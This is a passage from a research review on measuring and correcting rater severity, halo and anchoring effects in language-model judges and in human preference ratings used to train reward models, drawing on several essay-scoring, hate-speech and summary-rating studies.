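|---|---|
| Differences between essays on the same topic | 56.7% |
| Differences between topics | 3.5% |
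| Differences in severity between models | 16.7% |
| Changes in a model's severity between topics | 1.0% |
| Models' disagreements about particular essays | 14.3% |
| Differences between runs of the same model | 7.8% |

Severity accounts for more of the variation than anything except the essays. Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0 removed between 38% and 100% of the difference between runs, depending on the model. But no model's average score moved by more than 9 points, so severity does not come from random word choice.

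The three runs made it possible to separate the last two rows. A study with one run per essay would combine them into a single share of 22.1%, and about a third of what looked like disagreement between models would be noise. Sachdeva and Boudol collected one set of answers per comment from each model. This has little effect on their estimates of average severity, because the noise largely cancels over many comments, but it means they can't measure how often a model would change its answer about a particular comment.

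The models in Sunkavalli's audit were consistent but not especially accurate. Nine of the twelve reached a reliability of 0.80 with a single run, and the other three needed two runs. But on three of the four sets of English essays, even the most accurate model differed from the human score by more than the two trained human raters typically differed from each other.

### Severity depends on the task and the wording

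A model's severity on one task poorly predicts its severity on another. Llama 3.3 70B was the only model more lenient than the human standard on the Portuguese essays, but it scored the English essays an average of 19% of the scale lower than the human raters did. On the hateful comments, it was further from the median person than any of the other eight models.

More capable models aren't reliably closer to people in severity either. When Sachdeva and Boudol extended their test to 33 models, those that scored higher on a general capability index tended to flag comments less readily (a correlation of 0.52), which brought them closer to human severity. On the Portuguese essays, however, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were among the three harshest judges.

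Changing the rubric can shift severity even when the essays stay the same. When Sunkavalli asked for one overall score instead of five separate ones, the models' severity shifted by −0.79 to +0.41 standard deviations of the human scores. A developer who corrects scores from one rubric using a judge's severity measured with another could make the scores worse.

Paraphrasing the rubric barely changed the models' order of severity in Portuguese but changed it considerably in English. The rank correlation between the orders before and after (Kendall's tau) was 0.89 in Portuguese and 0.56 in English, well short of the 0.8 that Sunkavalli required. Eleven models form 55 pairs, of which about 3 changed order in Portuguese and 12 in English. The overall spread in severity was more stable, shrinking from 33% to 26% of the scale on one set of English essays. We can therefore be more confident that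 judges differ in severity on English essays than about which of them is harshest.

*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* tested smaller changes to the prompt, such as typos, line breaks and synonyms. It estimated how widely quality varied among items with the same score, and how much that spread changed between versions of the prompt. It counted a change of up to 10% as acceptable. None of the seven judges met the paper's standards on every criterion. Larger models were usually steadier when they judged text, but size gave no such advantage with images. When the models judged the fluency of summaries, the spread changed by 6% for GPT-4o and 60% for GPT-4o-mini.

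### Severity toward particular criteria and groups

A single severity value can also hide opposite tendencies within one rubric. In the study by Jiao and colleagues, DeepSeek V3 looked almost neutral across three criteria combined (0.05 logits). When the researchers analysed each criterion separately, the model was lenient on whether students had completed the task (−0.30) and harsh on their use of language (0.54).

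Sachdeva and Boudol looked for such tendencies by adding a term to the facet model for each of the 90 combinations of language model and question. Thirty of these terms differed significantly from zero, whereas chance alone would produce about nine even at p < 0.1, the loosest significance level they used. The language models were more likely than their overall severity predicted to call a comment hate speech, but generally less likely to say that it dehumanised people or called for violence or genocide.

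One comment told an immigrant, with a swear word, to learn the language. About 65% of people but only 22% of models rated it as dehumanising. Another described violence against disabled people. Both people and models rated it as a call for violence, but 75% of people and only 11% of models rated it as a call for mass killing. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest the models interpret the most serious questions literally but apply the general label "hate speech" to almost any negative language about a group. They suspect safety training is the cause but did not test this.

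They also estimated whether each model's severity changed with the group that a comment targeted. Of 126 combinations of model and group, 82 showed a significant difference. Every model flagged comments about Muslims more readily than its overall severity predicted, and most flagged comments about gay people less readily. These estimates measure departures from human ratings, so some of the differences could come from the human raters. If they were too tolerant of comments about one group, an even-handed model would appear oversensitive to comments about that group.

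Severity may also vary with essay quality. On the Portuguese essays, the models' average score was 62 points above the human score for the weakest fifth and 216 points below it for the strongest fifth. Errors in the human scores explain part of this pattern. The essays with the lowest human scores include some that people underrated, and a fair second rater would score those higher. To avoid this problem, Sunkavalli grouped the English essays by the first human rater's score and compared the models with the second rater. The models still compressed the scale on two of the four sets, but not on a third, and the pattern reversed on the fourth, a set of long narratives.

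### What happens when a model changes version

Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the Portuguese essays. Agreement here means quadratically weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones and equals 1 for perfect agreement.

| Change of model | Change in average score | Change in agreement with people (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | +0.025 to +0.059 |
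| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | −0.128 to −0.090 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | −0.021 to −0.001 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | +0.122 to +0.172 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | −0.013 to +0.030 |

To test whether chance could explain these shifts, Sunkavalli repeatedly reversed the signs of the essays' score changes at random. If an update had no effect, increases and decreases would be equally likely, so the reversed data show how large an average change chance can produce. All five shifts were larger than the 99% limit, which accounted for testing several pairs at once.

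The shifts had no consistent direction. Claude Sonnet became more lenient in one update and much harsher in the next, so the first shift would not have predicted the second. The Llama comparison is between two generations rather than successive versions. All the models ran on one commercial platform, and changes to its software may have contributed to the shifts.

Agreement with people clearly changed in four of the five comparisons, contrary to Sunkavalli's prediction that updates would change severity but not agreement. A developer who tracked only agreement would notice most of these updates, but would not learn whether the new judge was harsher or more lenient. Developers may also lose access to the old version before they can compare it with the new one. Claude Sonnet 4 has no English scores because its provider withdrew access during the study.

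### The question-order test

Sachdeva and Boudol's test of question order is the closest completed use of a facet model to measure the effect of a prompt on language model raters. It had four steps:

1. Each model answered the ten questions about 70 comments, starting with the comment's general sentiment and moving on to more serious matters such as violence and genocide.
2. The models answered again with the order reversed, so that the question about genocide came before the one about sentiment.
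3. The researchers fitted the facet model to both sets of answers. They held the hatefulness of each comment and the difficulty of each question at their human values, which gave every model two severities on the same scale, α for the original order and αᴿ for the reversed order.
4. They tested whether the two severities differed by more than their standard errors could explain, and converted the difference into an odds ratio, e^(αᴿ − α).

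The difference αᴿ − α corresponds to the total condition effect, δⱼ, in the model for anchored prompts. An odds ratio of 1 means the order made no difference. Most models became more severe when the order was reversed, so they were less likely to call comments hateful. The change was significant only for the four models with the lowest capability scores: Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-OSS 120B, Grok 4.1 and MiniMax M2.5.

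Among these four, the odds ratio ranged from 1.31 (0.27 logits) for MiniMax M2.5 to 1.84 (0.61 logits) for GPT-OSS 120B. Suppose a model is choosing between "agree" and "strongly agree" that a comment is insulting, and the two are equally likely in the original order. In the reversed order, the chance of "strongly agree" falls from 50% to 43% with an odds ratio of 1.31, and to 35% with one of 1.84.

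The published prompts are not exact reversals of each other. The last two questions, including the one about hate speech, stayed at the end in both versions, and the question about dehumanisation lost an example in the reversed one. The reversed prompt also kept the original order in its answer template, so a model that followed the template would have written its answer about sentiment first both times. The shift may therefore come from reading the questions in a different order rather than from seeing its own earlier answers, unless the model had already worked through the questions in its reasoning.

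The size of the effect is uncertain too. Sachdeva and Boudol argue that random variation between runs would not greatly increase their standard errors, because they had up to 5,990 comments, but this test used only 70. The facet model also treats the ten answers about each comment as independent, although the language model writes them together, so the standard errors may be too small.

Asking each question in a separate prompt reduced MiniMax M2.5's severity by 0.63 logits, a larger change than any significant effect of reversing the order. The other models with complete results changed in severity by no more than 0.18 logits.

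### Halo and the ranking of judges

Halo is hard to detect from correlations with human scores. In *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026), language models scored second-language writing both overall and on particular aspects. Their overall score sometimes correlated better with human scores for an aspect than their own score for that aspect did. A judge can therefore appear to assess several qualities well when it is assessing only one.

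Sunkavalli measured halo as the correlation between a judge's residuals for different criteria. The correlation averaged 0.26 for the models on the Portuguese essays and 0.15 for human raters on English essays. The difference just exceeded the preregistered minimum of 0.10.

That comparison involved different languages and rubrics, so Sunkavalli had eleven models score two sets of English essays on the same criteria as the human raters. Sunkavalli then analysed all their scores together and found the opposite result.

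| Essays | Median halo for the models | Halo for the two human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

The same people's halo was between 0.00 and 0.26 when Sunkavalli analysed their scores without the models'. It probably rose in the joint analysis because that analysis estimates each essay's quality mainly from the eleven models' scores. If a person scores an essay higher than the models do, all of that person's residuals for it rise together, which looks like halo even if the person judged each criterion separately. Sunkavalli ran the second comparison after seeing the result of the first, and considers it unresolved whether models show more halo than trained people.

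The audit also tested whether severity distorts the choice of judge. Sunkavalli estimated each model's severity on half the Portuguese essays, subtracted it from the scores on the other half, and ranked the models by agreement with people before and after the correction. Sixteen of the 66 pairs of models changed order, but the largest reversal was only 0.029 in kappa. Randomly shuffling the corrections between models could produce reversals of up to 0.107, so the result was null.

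This test could detect only large reversals. The five best judges were within 0.031 of each other before the correction, so the data can't determine their order.

### Agreement and fit can mislead

Language models can agree closely with each other and still differ from people, so a developer who checks only whether the models agree can miss the difference. In Sachdeva and Boudol's study, the nine models' agreement on whether a comment was hate speech was 0.86, where 1 is perfect. This was the second highest for any of the ten questions. Their agreement with the median person on that question was 0.70 on a similar measure, the lowest for any question.

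Measuring agreement also did not reveal problems with the answer options. The models' agreement on the violence question was 0.76, but the thresholds between its answer options were out of order, as they were for the dehumanisation and genocide questions. This can happen when raters seldom choose the middle options. A model may treat a call for violence as either present or absent, so that five options give little more information than two.

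A facet model fitted to the language models' answers alone ranked the comments much as the human scale did, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but it placed the most serious questions much further apart than the human scale did. The language models could therefore replace people fairly well for ranking comments, but a given score would not mean the same thing on both scales.

Fit statistics also need careful interpretation. In the overall scores that Jiao and colleagues analysed, the two human examiners had the lowest infit, at about 0.6. They took this as a possible sign of centrality, meaning that the examiners avoided the ends of the scale. But Jin and Eckes found in simulations that infit is an unreliable measure of centrality. A rater who is more consistent than the rest of the panel will also have a low infit.

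In Sunkavalli's audit, infit was between 0.11 and 0.78. Scores for the five criteria were much more alike than the facet model predicts for independent judgements, so the model's standard errors aren't reliable. But the findings on severity don't depend on the model, because every judge scored every essay and the raw averages put the judges in the same order.

### Which cases are hard to judge?

Two groups of raters may broadly agree about quality but find different cases difficult. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* examines this with 1,600 news summaries, which eight people and 17 small language models rated for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. The researchers fitted one facet model to the people's ratings and another to the language models', then measured how far each summary's ratings fell from the predicted ones.

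For example, suppose the facet model predicts ratings of 3.8, 4.1 and 4.4 from three raters, and they give 5, 4 and 2. The predictions are off by 1.2, 0.1 and 2.4, an average of 1.23. The researchers call this average "residual hardness". It is high when raters disagree in ways that their severity can't explain. It doesn't show which rater is right, and it can be low for a summary that every rater misjudges in the same way.

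Human and language model estimates of quality had a rank correlation of 0.37, but the correlation for residual hardness on each criterion was only 0.09. That correlation was still 0.09 with only the three expert raters and the seven largest models.

The language models and the human raters differed most on consistency and coherence. A case counted as hard if its residual hardness was above the median for that group of raters. Consistency was hard in 75% of cases for the language models and 51% for people, while coherence was hard in 35% for the language models and 57% for people. Checking a summary's facts against the article may be especially difficult for small models, while people may disagree more about what makes a text well organised.

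Noise could partly explain the low correlation of 0.09. An average over eight ratings is imprecise, and an average over three expert ratings is even less precise. Splitting the human raters into two groups and comparing the residual hardness from each group would show how high a correlation to expect. Without that comparison, the difference between criteria is stronger evidence than the low correlation.

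A simple classifier could partly predict which cases would be easy for people but hard for language models, using features such as the summary's length and the number of digits in it. Given one such case and one other case, it picked the right one 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That might help a developer decide which cases to send to a person first, but it would miss many that should be sent.

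### How good are the human scores?

Each study's comparison with people depends on the quality of its human ratings. The Portuguese essays each have one human score, taken from websites that correct practice essays, with no record of who marked them. If those scores are too generous, the −189-point result overstates Claude Sonnet 4.6's harshness. The 219-point spread between models would remain, because a different human standard would move every model's result by the same amount.

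The 70 comments in the question-order test each had more than 200 human ratings, enough to estimate the raters' average opinion precisely. Many comments in the target-group analysis had far fewer, with a minimum of four. In the Chinese writing study, one of the two examiners also supplied the scored examples that the language models learned from, so the models' agreement with that examiner is not an independent check on their accuracy.

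In the study of news summaries, how well the language models agreed with people depended heavily on which people were included. Quality estimates from the seven largest models had a rank correlation of 0.41 with those from all eight people (five crowd workers and three experts) and 0.69 with those from the experts alone.

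## How can rater effects be removed from preference data?

Developers can keep a rater's severity out of preference data by having the same person compare both responses in a pair. If different people have already scored the responses separately, developers can estimate each person's severity and correct the scores before turning them into pairs. Neither method removes a bias such as favoring long answers, because that bias changes which response a rater chooses.

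### How severity gets into pairs

Differences in rater severity can reverse a preference when a developer pairs responses scored by different raters. In this example, two raters each score two responses out of 10, and response C is the only one they both score.

| | Harsh rater | Lenient rater |
|---|---|---|
| Response A | 6 | |
| Response B | | 7 |
| Response C | 4 | 7 |

B's raw score is higher than A's, 7 to 6. But the harsh rater, who scored A, gave C three points less than the lenient rater, who scored B. Adding three points to A's score gives 9, so A beats B. This makes sense because the harsh rater scored A two points above C, while the lenient rater gave B and C the same score.

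A correction based on one shared response is unreliable. If each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 1, the adjusted two-point gap between A and B has a standard deviation of 2, compared with 1.41 for the raw gap. With 25 shared responses, the adjusted gap's standard deviation falls to 1.44, so the correction adds almost no noise. A many-facet Rasch model makes the same kind of comparison with all the shared responses at once, in logits instead of points.

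Averaging doesn't remove the effect of a rater's severity unless the same raters score every response. If one of the three people who score response A gives scores three points too low, and that person doesn't score response B, A's average is one point too low compared with B's.

Errors in turning ratings into preferences can go unnoticed. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, that took months to find. Correcting the ratings changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples.

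Severity mostly reverses close pairs, because a large difference in quality outweighs a difference in severity. Those pairs matter a lot in training. When Wu trained two reward models on data with 30% of the preferences reversed, reversing the closest pairs nearly eliminated the average gap between preferred and rejected responses, while reversing the clearest pairs left it largely intact. This test exaggerates the damage, because severity wouldn't reverse every close pair. Ordinary accuracy checks may also miss the problem, because randomly reversing 10% of the preferences lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points.

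Direct comparisons avoid the effect of rater severity, but people's direct choices often differ from their own ratings. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 students judge 720 pairs of responses. The students rated each response from 1 to 5, and at another time they chose the better response in each pair or declared a tie. Students' ratings matched their direct choices in only 60% of cases and favoured the opposite response in 12%. Some of this mismatch may be ordinary inconsistency, which would also appear if people answered the same question twice. Students agreed with each other about as often in both formats, so the study is not evidence that direct comparisons are more reliable.

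### A facet model of OpenAI's summary ratings

*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) fits a many-facet Rasch model to ratings that OpenAI collected to compare ways of summarising news articles. Fifteen trained raters scored summaries of 639 articles on coverage, factual accuracy, coherence and overall quality, each on a scale from 1 to 7. The summaries came from 19 sources, including language models trained in different ways, human writers, and a baseline that copied each article's first three sentences.

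For summaries rated by at least two people, agreement (weighted kappa) ranged from 0.31 for coherence to 0.50 for factual accuracy. These values are low partly because raters gave so many 7s. Three raters were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe. One of the severe raters also strongly favoured the middle of the scale. The paper plots the severities without listing them and reports no infit or outfit statistics, so it is hard to tell how much the raters differed in severity or how consistently each person rated.

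Before the adjustment, T5, which had been trained on news summaries, had the highest raw average of any model, and the best model trained with human feedback came third. After the adjustment, two models trained with human feedback ranked above both T5 and the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that raw averages could lead a developer to choose the wrong model, though they call the analysis a proof of concept.

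Rater severity may not explain the change in ranking. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they saw, so a harsh rater would have lowered every source's average by about the same amount, and correcting for severity should have little effect on the ranking. A simpler model with no rater terms had already moved one of the human-feedback models from third place to second.

The estimates may not be comparable between sources either. The researchers couldn't estimate a single model with a term for the source, so they fitted a separate model for each source. Each model has its own zero point, and the paper doesn't explain how the 19 sets of estimates were put on one scale. A source could therefore have moved up or down just because its zero point was different.

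### An offset and a slope for each rater

PEBS, a method introduced by Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, estimates how each person turns quality into a score. It uses a reward model's output as the measure of quality, so the raters don't need to have scored the same responses. For rater j, the formula is

score = αⱼ × reward + βⱼ + error.

The offset, βⱼ, is low for a harsh rater. The slope, αⱼ, is small for a rater who uses only a narrow part of the scale. PEBS first fits a separate line to each person's scores. A line based on a few scores is unreliable, so PEBS then moves it toward the group's line, which statisticians call shrinkage:

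shrunk offset = ω × own offset + (1 − ω) × group offset, where ω = τ² / (τ² + V).

Here τ² is the variance of the true offsets across raters, and V is the error variance of this rater's estimated offset. V falls as the rater supplies more scores, so ω rises toward 1 and the rater's own line gets more weight. The slope has its own τ², V and ω.

In the PRISM dataset, for example, people from 75 countries scored chatbot responses from 0 to 100. Raj estimated that τ² was 115.7 for offsets and 26.2 for slopes, and that single scores had an error variance of about 552. With five scores from a rater, the offset's V is 552/5, or about 110, so its ω is 115.7 / (115.7 + 110) = 0.51. If rewards have a variance of 1, the slope's V is also 110, so its ω is only 0.19. The table applies these figures to an invented harsh rater, with rewards measured relative to their average over the responses that the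 rater scored.

| | Offset | Slope | Predicted score when the reward is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group's line | 60 | 8 | 68 |
| Shrunk line, 5 scores | 53.9 | 7.2 | 61.1 |
| Shrunk line, 20 scores | 50.3 | 6.1 | 56.4 |
| Rater's own line | 48 | 4 | 52 |

Raj tested PEBS on 1,394 people in PRISM by predicting scores left out of the fitting. The typical error was 25.5 points with one line for everyone, 23.7 with a separate line for each person and 23.3 with shrunk lines. Shrinkage reduced the error by 8.6% compared with a single line (95% interval 7.6% to 9.4%). The reduction was 5.9% in a stricter test that left out whole conversations, and 9.7% on PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful responses were.

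Most of the gain on PRISM came from correcting the offset, which on its own reduced the error by 7.5%. Correcting only the slope reduced it by 0.7%. The offset correction helped even when Raj shuffled the rewards, so most of the benefit comes from knowing whether a person tends to score high or low. An error of 23 points leaves a lot of variation that neither the reward nor the rater's habits explain.

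PEBS improves the calibration of the reward model's predictions but doesn't change which responses it picks. It adjusts the rewards with an increasing linear function, which preserves their order, so the model picked the preferred response in 68.3% of pairs with or without shrinkage. The Bradley–Terry loss, which also depends on how confident the model is, fell by 5.7% on average. A minority of unusual raters accounted for most of that improvement, and the median change was close to zero.

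PEBS predicts people's scores but does not clean the training data. A developer could put all the scores on one scale by using the line in reverse, subtracting a rater's offset from each score and dividing by the slope. The corrected scores would then carry over the reward model's biases. For example, if the model overrates long responses, a rater who by chance saw many of them would look harsh.

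### Raters with few labels

Shrinkage matters most when each rater has given only a few labels. A standard Rasch adjustment corrects for a rater's full estimated severity, including the part due to chance. The table uses the PRISM variances to compare the typical error, in points, left in a rater's offset with no correction, a full correction and a shrunk correction.

| Scores from the rater | No correction | Full correction | Shrunk correction |
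|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10.8 | 13.6 | 8.4 |
| 5 | 10.8 | 10.5 | 7.5 |
| 20 | 10.8 | 5.3 | 4.7 |

With three scores per person, a full correction is worse than none. This result assumes that the analyst knows the variances and estimates only the offset. In practice, PEBS also estimates a slope. Raj found that it did worse than fitting a single line for everyone at about three scores per person, but better from five. Fitting a separate line for each person without shrinkage required 20 scores per person to match the single line.

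A Bayesian Rasch model, which places a prior distribution on severity, also shrinks uncertain estimates toward the group. It suits rating scales with few categories, which PEBS handles poorly. On MultiPref, a dataset with a five-point scale, PEBS reduced error by only 0.5%, although a formula for forecasting its benefit had predicted 18%. However, a Rasch model needs different raters to score the same responses, and in many preference datasets they rarely do.

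Shrinkage improves predictions on average but can make them worse for some people, as PEBS did for 28% of the people in PRISM. It treats an unusual rater who has supplied few scores as more typical than they are. Raj notes that this could matter if people from under-represented groups tend to supply fewer ratings, and recommends checking the results for minority raters.

### Raters whose state changes

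A single offset per person also assumes that people rate the same way throughout. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes that stressful working conditions could change what annotators prefer. Someone who spends weeks reading about abuse and self-harm might start to favour responses that offer immediate, unconditional emotional support. Pairwise comparison would not cancel this change, because the change affects which response the annotator chooses.

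They illustrate the possible effect with invented numbers. Suppose 20% of labels come from annotators in such a state, and the state raises the probability of choosing the more validating response by 15 percentage points. The overall probability then rises by 3 points, say from 50% to 53%. A reward model that fits the new probability exactly gives the validating response an extra 0.12 in reward. Adding more annotators under the same conditions would not remove the shift.

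The paper proposes an audit but reports no measurements of annotators or models. The audit would give models 200 prompts, some about grief or loneliness and some neutral, and measure how quickly and how strongly the responses validate the user's feelings. A planned pilot would compare three versions of one model from successive stages of training. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that even a positive result would not show that annotators' distress was the cause. A more direct test would have annotators judge some comparisons twice, early and late in their work, and check whether their choices changed more after distressing material than after neutral material.

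### Annotators who see a model's suggestion first

Some annotation tools show raters a model's suggested label before they choose their own. If the suggestion anchors their choice, the model's errors can enter the training data as human judgements.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested how GPT-4's suggestions affect human labels. Their 410 annotators chose which themes applied to excerpts from community conversations. In the main experiment, five people labelled each of 200 excerpts about the COVID-19 pandemic, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. Without suggestions, the majority labels included 40% of the themes GPT-4 had picked. When annotators saw GPT-4's suggestions, the figure was 81–87%, depending on how the tool displayed them.

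The suggestions also made GPT-4 look much more accurate. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, was 0.47 against labels from people who hadn't seen its suggestions and 0.79 against labels from people who had. Some of the increase could be legitimate, because a suggestion may remind an annotator of a theme they would have missed. We can't tell how much, because the study had no independent correct answers.

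*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) did have trusted answers. Participants fact-checked sentences written by a language model, with different kinds of help from an AI assistant. The researchers focused on 280 sentences about which the assistant was unsure. When the assistant showed its reasoning and verdict, participants were more accurate than unassisted raters if the verdict was right and less accurate if it was wrong. Showing only search results and quoted evidence raised accuracy from 71% to 79% where the assistant's verdict was right, and did not lower it where the verdict was wrong. In a later round, when the raters had more practice, the evidence no longer helped, and showing everything, including the assistant's confidence, reduced overall accuracy.

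People also differ in how readily they accept suggestions. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators checked figures that an AI system had extracted from tables of emissions data. Those with a favourable view of AI left more of the system's errors uncorrected, while those with a negative view more often changed figures that were already right. More than half of the annotators didn't answer the survey about their attitudes, so this pattern may not hold for everyone.

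An older study, *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), was more reassuring. Two groups of annotators accepted about 70% of the suggested labels throughout the task, and the researchers concluded that the annotators had remained critical. But a stable acceptance rate only shows that the annotators did not become more trusting over time, and the suggestions could have influenced them from the start.

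Asking people to review their choices afterwards may not catch errors. In an experiment by Wu, 50 participants chose the better of two AI responses and then explained their choice. In 200 cases, the explanation page secretly showed the response they had rejected in place of the one they had chosen. Participants noticed only 9% of these swaps, and some praised details that appeared only in the rejected response.

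None of these studies measured how a suggested score or preferred response changes people's preference labels, so the size of the effect in reward model training data is unknown. Developers could measure it by hiding the suggestion from a random share of annotators, or by recording each annotator's label before showing them the suggestion.

### Could the disagreement reflect real values?

Critics of this kind of correction could object that annotators often disagree because they want different things. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite research showing that annotators' beliefs and identities affect which comments they label as toxic. Treating such differences as rater error would remove information about what people value.

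Correcting severity need not do this, because a constant offset never changes which response a person prefers. Take three raters who score the same two responses:

| | Response A | Response B | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 8 | 6 | A by 2 |
| Rater 2 | 5 | 3 | A by 2 |
| Rater 3 | 5 | 7 | B by 2 |

Rater 2 is three points harsher than rater 1 but has the same preference, and correcting the offset makes their scores identical. Rater 3 still prefers B after any such correction. With enough ratings, a facet model can show that severity doesn't explain rater 3's pattern of scores. It can't determine whether rater 3 is careless, has noticed an error that the others missed, or has different values. If a developer then combines everyone's scores into one reward, that reward will usually rank the responses as the majority does, and statistics can't settle whether it should.

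Even a constant offset can reflect a rater's values. Someone who rates every response in PluriHarms as more harmful than other people do may have a stricter moral standard. Removing the offset preserves their ranking of the responses but discards their opinion about which ones are too harmful. This matters if developers use the ratings to decide which responses a model should refuse to give.

Stable differences between raters can come from how they use the scale as well as from their values. A habit of using only the middle of the scale, for example, would be just as stable as a difference in values. Raj attributes most of the variation in slopes on PRISM to values because it is much larger than the noise in the estimates, but this doesn't rule out such habits. The only significant link with demographics was between gender and the offset, and it explained less than 2% of the variance.

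Some disagreement seems to depend on how researchers ask the question. Dsouza and Kovatchev found little overlap between the cases annotators disagreed on when giving ratings and those they disagreed on when making direct choices. If fixed values caused most of the disagreement, annotators should usually disagree on the same cases in both formats. However, only two people judged each case, so chance would also have kept the overlap low.

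### From corrected ratings to a trained model

No published study appears to have corrected human ratings with a facet model, trained a reward model on the corrected ratings, and then used that reward model to train a language model. Raj comes closest, with two briefly described experiments that used PEBS.

In one experiment, Raj relabelled preference pairs using the corrected rewards and trained new models on them with direct preference optimization. Accuracy in predicting the preferences of people outside the training data rose by 8.8 percentage points for a Llama model and 12.9 for a Mistral model. The correction itself may not have caused these gains, because corrected and uncorrected rewards rank two responses in the same order for any one rater with a positive slope. Unless the relabelling compared scores across raters, the gains probably came from replacing human labels with the reward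 model's labels. Relabelling the same pairs with uncorrected rewards would test this.

In the other experiment, which used reinforcement learning, training with uncorrected rewards broke down once the model had moved far enough from its starting point, while training with corrected rewards did not. This result also has a simpler possible explanation. Multiplying every reward by a smaller slope weakens the rewards relative to the penalty for moving away from the original model, which could stabilise training without any information about raters. Raj reports no human ratings of either set of models' answers.

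A reward model's own scores can hide the effect of bad labels. Wu trained reward models on data with different shares of the labels reversed at random, then used each model to pick the best of up to 64 responses. When half the labels were reversed, a reward model trained on the original labels scored the picks no higher than random choices. Yet the model that made the picks gave them higher and higher scores as it had more responses to choose from.

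## Does adjustment make judge scores more accurate?

Adjusting a judge's scores makes them more accurate when the judge is consistently too harsh or too lenient. In the most direct test, Sunkavalli used 100 human-scored essays to correct language model judges, and the judges' typical error fell from 191 points out of 1,000 to between 154 and 160. Most of the remaining error was disagreement about particular essays, which correcting the scale can't fix.

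### Three ways to correct a score

Sunkavalli compared three methods that each use a linking set to learn how the judge's scores relate to human scores, then apply that relationship to other essays. The table shows an invented linking set of five essays, where the judge's average is 500 and the human average is 600.

| Judge's score | Human score | Mean offset | Linear equating | Equipercentile mapping |
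|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 500 | 500 | 440 | 400 |
| 450 | 400 | 550 | 520 | 500 |
| 500 | 700 | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| 550 | 600 | 650 | 680 | 700 |
| 600 | 800 | 700 | 760 | 800 |

A mean offset adds the difference between the two averages, here 100 points, to every score. Linear equating also stretches or shrinks the scale, here using the straight line that best predicts the human scores, 600 + 1.6 × (judge's score − 500). Equipercentile mapping replaces each score with the human score of the same rank, so the judge's second-lowest score, 450, becomes the second-lowest human score, 500.

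The typical error, measured as the square root of the average squared error (root mean square), is 138 points for the judge's original scores, 95 with the offset, 85 with the line and 89 with equipercentile mapping.

Sunkavalli tested the correction on the twelve judges' real scores for the Portuguese essays. Each of 200 rounds used a random linking set to calculate the correction and 400 other essays to measure the error. Sunkavalli ran this test after the preregistered analysis, so its results are exploratory.

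| Correction | Essays in the linking set | Typical error, average of the judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 191 |
| Mean offset | 10 | 167 |
| Mean offset | 30 | 162 |
| Mean offset | 100 | 160 |
| Linear equating | 100 | 154 |
| Equipercentile mapping | 100 | 178 |

Ten essays were enough to get most of the benefit of the offset. It is unclear whether the offset or linear equating is better, since their 95% intervals (148 to 173 and 142 to 167) largely overlap. All three methods work on raw scores, and Sunkavalli did not test the fair scores from a facet model in the same way.

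Sunkavalli attributes the poor result of equipercentile mapping to overfitting to chance patterns in the linking set. The published figures suggest a simpler reason, which is that the mapping gives the judge's scores the same spread as the human scores. A judge that agrees only moderately with people makes smaller errors when its scores stay closer to the average. If two sets of scores have the same average, the same standard deviation s and a correlation of r, the typical difference between them is s√(2(1 − r)). The human scores had a standard deviation of about 180 points, and their correlation with the judges averaged 0.515, which gives a typical difference of 177 points. The best straight-line mapping leaves an error of s√(1 − r²), or 154 points. Both results match the table almost exactly.

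Giving every essay the average human score, without reading it, would produce a typical error of about 180 points, the standard deviation of the human scores. The uncorrected judges did worse than that, and linear equating did only 14% better. The judges may be more accurate than this implies, because each essay had only one human score, which had errors of its own.

Some studies aim to match the spread of human scores. *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (2026) compares corrections from linking sets of 8, 32 and 128 conversations by how closely the corrected scores match the distribution of human scores. This is a sensible aim when a new judge replaces an old one and scores need to stay comparable, but individual scores can be inaccurate even when the distributions match.

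More flexible methods need more human scores. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared a linear correction with a neural network that reshapes the whole distribution. With 100 human-scored examples, the two had equal errors on individual items and the linear correction matched the distribution better. With 1,500, the network was better on every measure.

Correcting a judge's scale rarely improves how it ranks responses. *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) tested 17 correction methods, and 14 significantly reduced error on held-out data, but the median rank correlation with human scores was 0.494 both before and after correction. Any correction that keeps higher scores above lower ones leaves the ranking unchanged, and in practice the other methods didn't improve it either.

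### Pass marks

A correction can greatly reduce the number of wrong pass-fail decisions and still leave many. Sunkavalli set a pass mark of 600 and looked at Nova Lite, the harshest of the cheaper judges.

| | Wrongly failed | Wrongly passed | Total wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 56% | 1% | 57% |
| Mean offset | 10% | 16% | 26% |
| Linear equating | 10% | 16% | 26% |
| Equipercentile mapping | 14% | 14% | 28% |

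The percentages are shares of all essays, with the human score as the standard. Wrongful passes rose because the offset added about 148 points to every essay's score, including those of weak essays that the judge had rightly failed. Sunkavalli concludes that none of the judges should make pass-or-fail decisions on their own, even after correction.

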